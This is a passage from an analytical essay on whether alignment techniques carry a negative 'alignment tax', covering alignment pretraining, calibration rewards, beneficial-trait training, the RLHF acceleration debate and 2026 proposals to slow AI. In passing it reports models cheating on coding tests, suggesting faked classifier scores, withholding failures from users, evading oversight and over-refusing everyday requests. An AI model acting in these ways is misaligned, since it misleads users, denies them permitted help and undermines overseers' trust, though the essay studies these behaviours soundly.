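Huang and colleagues added safety data after the model had learned to reason. A developer can also mix alignment material into the text a model first learns from. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from text about AI systems that misbehave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For one model, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the data, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well.

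Tice and colleagues tested both models on questions that offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9 percent of the time. A large gap remained after both models received the same instruction and safety training. Average scores on seven capability tests fell from 49 percent to between 45 and 47 percent, depending on when the researchers added the documents, which they call a minimal tax. They were able to do only one run of each kind, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

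OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a follow-up on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on the documents about well-behaved AI, another on documents about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training. Their scores in science and competitive programming did not differ significantly, so the added documents had no measurable alignment tax. But the documents about well-behaved AI also did little to improve behavior. The copy trained on them did better on questions like those of Tice and colleagues, but in more realistic conversations it generally behaved no better than the copy trained on bad examples. When the models worked as agents, their average alignment did not differ significantly.

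### Rewards for calibration and beneficial traits

Calibration training could have a negative alignment tax, because better calibration makes a model both more honest and more useful. When a well-calibrated model says it is 80 percent sure, it is right about 80 percent of the time. Outcome supervision doesn't reward calibration, since a lucky guess earns the full reward however confident the model was. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method that also rewards accurate statements of confidence. A common measure of this accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence has a penalty of 0.9² = 0.81, while the same answer at 50 percent has a penalty of 0.25.

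The method substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy high, so its alignment tax was close to zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Weighting several answers to the same question by the model's stated confidence can also raise accuracy, but generating them takes more computation. *RL-ARC* (2026), a newer method that uses the Brier score, also aims only to improve calibration without giving up much accuracy.

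The strongest evidence for a negative tax comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, published by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues in June 2026. The researchers described 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model generate difficult conversations to test them. In one, a student had lost the data for a laboratory report due in 45 minutes. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, which determined the reward. The researchers trained one model on 95 percent ordinary reinforcement learning data and 5 percent of these conversations. A second model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on ordinary data.

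The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and health advice, by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It did significantly worse on three. On the 16 tests drawn from real user conversations, the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points. General ability is an unlikely explanation for all of this, since the improvements included less deception and less cheating on coding tasks. The model also scored higher on all four tests of general capability:

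| Test | Ordinary training | With beneficial traits | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | Yes |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% | No |
| Instruction-following | 16.4% | 17.6% | No |

This is close to the comparison needed to support AE Studio's argument. The aligned model was safer and more capable than a model trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computation, and the alignment data replaced ordinary training data instead of adding to it. Jagadeesh and colleagues claim only that they found no evidence of lost capability.

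It is unclear why science and coding scores rose. The researchers trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. It showed no significant improvement in alignment, so the rewards for beneficial traits caused the safety gains. But this comparison covered alignment and health tests, not science or coding, so the conversations might have improved those scores. A model that cheats less may also learn more from its coding practice. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user needs a classifier to pass a test that checks only its score. The ordinary model suggests faking the score, while the model trained on beneficial traits suggests building a better classifier. Another laboratory would need to repeat the experiment before anyone could rely on the capability gain.

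One drawback of the training was that the model refused 2.7 percent of everyday requests, up from 1.5 percent. The extra refusals do not explain the safety gains, because the model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

### The results compared

The table classes each result by its effect on capability or cost.

| Technique | Baseline | Effect on capability or cost | Tax |
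|---|---|---|---|
| SOO, Mistral 7B | Same model before fine-tuning | No clear change in MT-Bench | Near zero |
| SOO, Gemma 27B and CalmeRys 78B | Same models before fine-tuning | MT-Bench about 5% lower | Small positive |
| GRAM | One model trained on all the data | General performance close to baseline | Near zero |
| GRAM | Five models trained on filtered data | Similar performance for a fifth of the computation | Negative, on cost |
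| DirectRefusal | s1.1-32B before safety training | Reasoning accuracy down 31 points | Large positive |
| SafeChain | s1.1-32B before safety training | Reasoning accuracy down 7 points | Positive |
| Automated researchers' methods | Small open models before training | Instruction-following lower in all ten cases | Probably positive |
| Alignment pretraining | Same design trained on unaltered data | Average score down 2 to 4 points | Small positive |
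| OpenAI's alignment midtraining | Same model without the added documents | No significant change | Near zero, with little gain in alignment |
| Calibration rewards | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Accuracy maintained | Near zero |
| Beneficial-trait training | Same computation on ordinary data | Science up 4.7 points, software engineering up 7.1 | Negative, with more refusals |

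## Would such techniques make AI safer, or mainly speed it up?

If OpenAI's beneficial-trait result holds up, a developer could use the method to make a model both safer and better at software engineering, with no extra computation. But the developer would also be closer to building a system powerful enough to be dangerous. AE Studio thinks this tradeoff is worth making, mostly because of competition.

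### The argument from competition

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that companies will keep building more powerful AI because it makes money, whatever safety researchers would prefer, and that they will adopt whatever keeps them competitive. An alignment technique that made models more capable would therefore spread to every serious developer, including those indifferent to safety, without new laws or appeals to conscience. AE Studio prefers a negative tax to a zero tax because companies would have no reason to either refuse or adopt a technique with zero tax. The best case AE Studio can imagine is a technique that eliminates the risk of extinction and improves capability so much that nobody could compete to build AGI without it.

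AE Studio compares this to differential technological development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones. The comparison only partly fits, because a technique with a negative tax advances the same system whose dangers it is meant to reduce, and it does not slow down any technology.

Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, has made a similar case for what it calls alignment windfalls. A windfall is an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to raise its own profits within 3 to 12 months. It can raise profits without making the model more capable, for example by sparing the company a scandal or helping it hire people who care about safety. Governments and customers can create windfalls too, as Volvo's customers did when crash protection became a reason to buy its cars. Elicit's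 main example is its own product, which breaks research tasks into small steps that users can check. Elicit also notes that companies can only pursue windfalls they know about, and that a company that finds one has a reason to keep it secret. This is also a problem for AE Studio's argument, since a company that discovers a technique might gain a competitive advantage from it for years without the technique spreading.

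### Clean energy and open-weight models

In 2025 AE Studio adapted the argument for policymakers in Washington, who were growing wary of safety measures that might make the country lose its lead. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* compares alignment to solar power, which cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30. People once dismissed clean power as a luxury, but research, subsidies and scale made it the cheaper choice in many places. AE Studio's example is Georgetown, a conservative city in Texas that switched to renewable electricity because the long-term costs were lower and more stable.

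It made three proposals:

- The government could give computing credits, grants or preference in contracts to firms that use the best alignment methods or openly test new ones, without penalising other firms.
- AI agents could do alignment research on a large scale, which AE Studio thought worthwhile even if only about 1 percent of their output was useful.
- Data centres on federal land, or with federal funding, could have to set aside part of their computing power for "capability-friendly" alignment research.

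The analogy is flawed because nobody can make solar power cheaper by making it less clean, but a developer using RLHF can do something close to that by keeping the helpfulness training and skipping the harmlessness training. A utility's customers also get the same electricity whatever its source, whereas buyers of an AI system can't easily tell how well aligned it is.

That second difference matters for the subsidies. One reader asked whether the government could tell real alignment work from capability work that companies had relabelled to collect the money. AE Studio's own list of ten papers suggests it would struggle, since half reported only accuracy or answer quality. A subsidy that paid for a measured gain in safety over an equally capable model would be harder to abuse, but the proposals don't include this condition.

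AE Studio's Judd Rosenblatt also called for a "Manhattan Project" for alignment in *How Trump can make AI safe*, a Las Vegas Review-Journal piece written around the start of President Trump's second term. He wanted far more money for unconventional research. He also assumed a comfortable American lead, writing that China had not made the investments in computing it would need to compete.

By July 2026 that lead looked less secure. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify). Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a prominent leaderboard for front-end coding, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. Rosenblatt responded in a 2026 Wall Street Journal op-ed that America should build the world's most capable open-weight model and use GRAM to remove its dangerous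 knowledge before release. According to the summary in AE Studio's newsletter, *GRAM momentum edition*, he dismisses refusals as "safety theater" because the knowledge stays in the model, where users can get at it.

He has a point about refusals, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train them away, while GRAM's removals held up well against attempts to train the knowledge back in. But GRAM doesn't make a model more capable, so it gives nobody a reason to choose an American model over a Chinese one. Making the American model more capable would take money, chips and talent, and a person who wanted help with a cyberattack could still download a Chinese model. GRAM has also been tried only on much smaller models, the largest so far having 5 billion parameters to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

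### Would self-improvement preserve alignment?

AE Studio makes a more ambitious claim on its 2026 website. It expects models to keep learning and improving after release, and argues that the alignment that survives this will be the kind that also makes a model more capable, "so that improvement selects for it instead of stripping it out".

A system might improve itself by repeatedly trying out changes and keeping the ones that raise its score on some set of tasks. A safety property will tend to disappear if it lowers the score, or if some other change keeps the score as high without it. To last, the property has to be necessary for the gain, or at least the easiest way to get it, and the system must have no way of separating the property from the gain. For example, a model may do well at coding because it notices when its program fails a test, tells the user, and fixes the fault. Only the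 noticing and the fixing raise its score, so a later version could notice failures, fix the ones that affect its score, and not tell the user about the rest.

None of the techniques measured so far clearly passes. Developers can separate harmlessness from helpfulness, and GRAM's modules are designed to be separable from the rest of the model. Self-other overlap did not raise scores. Step-by-step rewards improved mathematical reasoning, but DeepSeek found a more efficient method. Beneficial-trait training is the best candidate, although nobody knows why it raised scores. If the model learned more because it cheated less during coding training, a developer could get the same benefit from coding tests that are harder to cheat.

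If a strong form of AE Studio's hypothesis about empathy were true, empathy would make AI safer as well as more capable. Predicting how people will react is useful, but a con artist can do it too. AE Studio suspects that an AI can't become really good at it without caring about people, but no experiment has shown this.

The claim is also too strong in the other direction. An improvement process can preserve an alignment property that adds no capability if the people running the process include that property in the scoring. Anthropic's automated researchers worked this way. The project scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect safety score, and used capability tests only to rule out methods that harmed capabilities. This works as long as people control the scoring and the safety tests measure the right thing. AE Studio's worry is more reasonable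 for a system whose scoring people no longer control, but such a system might still keep its values simply because it has them.

### How much did RLHF speed up AI?

Alignment research that makes AI more capable may also leave less time for alignment research. When a reader of the clean-energy post objected that superintelligence might arrive too soon for its plan to work, a defender replied that, given uncertain timelines, it was better for alignment to advance faster than it otherwise would. The reader said he would agree if timelines were independent of such work, "but they are not". AE Studio had conceded in the post that more capable models have more ways to get around human oversight.

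RLHF is the only case where people have tried to quantify this. Christiano, who had led much of OpenAI's early work on the method, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF mattered little to company profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as it became more important. He also argued that holding it back would have hidden how capable language models already were and made later progress more abrupt. He guessed "wildly" that all his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

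Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He credited RLHF with most of the success of ChatGPT, which had come out two months earlier and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought that ChatGPT's success owed more to its chat format, easy access and better underlying model, and that the public would soon have discovered how good language models were anyway. Once Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment, about $200 to $500 billion a year, Christiano was probably happy to accept $10 billion as an increase of 2 to 5 percent.

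They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release had sped up AGI. Christiano estimated that not releasing it would have delayed AGI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka thought 8 to 16 weeks was closer, because he expected much of the new money to go directly into the pursuit of AGI. He later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as an example of a product without RLHF, but the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was based on another commenter's guess.

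In the LessWrong copy of the same discussion, a critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it had done harm. Christiano answered that most research matters by making something happen sooner, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefit. That reasoning seems right to me, but he also admitted that most of the alignment methods RLHF was supposed to prepare for didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else.

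Christiano argued that RLHF did little harm because it had little commercial value. AE Studio can't fully rely on this defence, because its main example of a negative tax assumes RLHF was so valuable that every major lab had to adopt it. The more valuable RLHF was, the stronger that example is and the more RLHF probably accelerated AI.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model helps to show what the disagreement turns on. The numbers in it are invented. Suppose a technique would cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by $b$ percentage points if it worked on the most dangerous systems and their developers used it, and that the chance of both is $s$. Suppose also that it brings those systems forward by $m$ months, and that each month of safety research lost adds $r$ percentage points to the risk. The change in risk is

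$$\Delta R = rm - sb,$$

so the technique breaks even at $m = sb/r$.

If $b = 5$, $s = 10$ percent and $r = 0.1$, the expected benefit is half a percentage point, and the technique is worth having if it speeds up AI by less than five months. Even Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT, roughly two to four months, would fall within that limit. If the chance that the technique works where it matters is only 2 percent, the benefit falls to a tenth of a point and the limit to one month. A speed-up of the size Christiano estimated would then still be just acceptable, but one of the size Habryka estimated would do more harm than good. For a capability technique relabelled as safety, $s$ is zero, so any speed-up is a loss.

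The lost months, $m$, should count only progress that would not have happened otherwise. If a rival was about to find another way to the same capability gain, $m$ is close to zero, and AE Studio is betting that this is the case. The value of a month is harder to estimate. Christiano expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to the dangerous kind. If he is right, a month lost then would matter more than a month lost now.

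### Other objections

A reader of the 2024 post pointed out that alignment work could make AI more useful on average while dangerous AI remained easier to build than safe AI. Every company might get a better chatbot from its alignment team, yet the easiest way to build a system that could transform the world might still produce an unsafe one. AE Studio agreed and said it was looking for techniques powerful enough to change which kind of system developers would build, rather than celebrating every capability gain from alignment research. But existing examples such as RLHF don't show that anyone can find such a technique.

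Another reader argued that RLHF makes alignment worse because it trains a model to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, so developers see good behaviour and stop looking for underlying problems. AE Studio replied that this was "empirically false" for current models, which without RLHF would explain how to make anthrax to anyone who asked. Christiano had answered the same objection in 2023 by noting that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to study the failures it hides. AE Studio's reply is a good one about misuse, but it doesn't settle the reader's main concern, which was whether a well-behaved model gives its developers false confidence.

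The objection that an agent serving a second goal will serve its first less well is correct for an ideal agent. If $A(x)$ measures how well plan $x$ achieves the agent's own goal, no plan can beat the one that maximises $A$, and an agent that also gives weight to other people's interests will sometimes choose a different plan. Rosenblatt replies that those interests should be part of the agent's own goal, but this redefines success and does not change the mathematics. A negative tax is still possible for real systems, which are far from ideal, but the advantage of caring about others could shrink as systems get better at planning and at faking concern.

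AE Studio also worries about the opposite error, a taboo on capability research that stops people from finding good alignment techniques. It surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70 percent disagreed that alignment research with "some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done", and about 65 percent disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to advancing capabilities than they were.

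But both statements are extreme. Almost any research has some probability of advancing capabilities, so a researcher could reject the first statement and still want to avoid most work that does. The survey suggests that few alignment researchers want a complete taboo. It didn't ask whether they expected negative taxes, or how much acceleration they would accept for a given gain in safety.

### Is slowing down unrealistic?

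If nobody can slow AI down, an alignment technique that spreads through competition is worth a good deal even if it speeds AI up somewhat. AE Studio took this view in 2024, when it called the pull towards more capable AI "fairly-obviously-inescapable". In 2025 it agreed with David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, that stopping AI would be "like ordering the tides to stop", though it acknowledged in a footnote that a global pause might eventually become plausible.

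In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*), although the signatories' comments showed that they disagreed about a good deal. In September Amodei published a plan for slowing down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

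*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Associated Press, ABC News, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed common safety standards and, as the hardest step, an international speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves. He argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage. The obstacles included competition with China, opposition from Trump, and the profits the companies hoped to make. The plan also met a legal obstacle within a week, when subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued four of them, claiming that an agreement to slow down illegally restrained competition. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said the work could begin without one.

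AE Studio was right about the incentives. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among AI developers that no lab could risk slowing down alone. But "inescapable" now looks too strong, since several of the people who would have to slow down have asked for a way to do it together. If they find one, a technique that speeds up AI will use up time that the agreement was meant to provide, and techniques with a modest positive tax will become practical because every company will bear it. Amodei has already committed Anthropic to one such burden, giving outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops so that they can monitor its safety practices, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.
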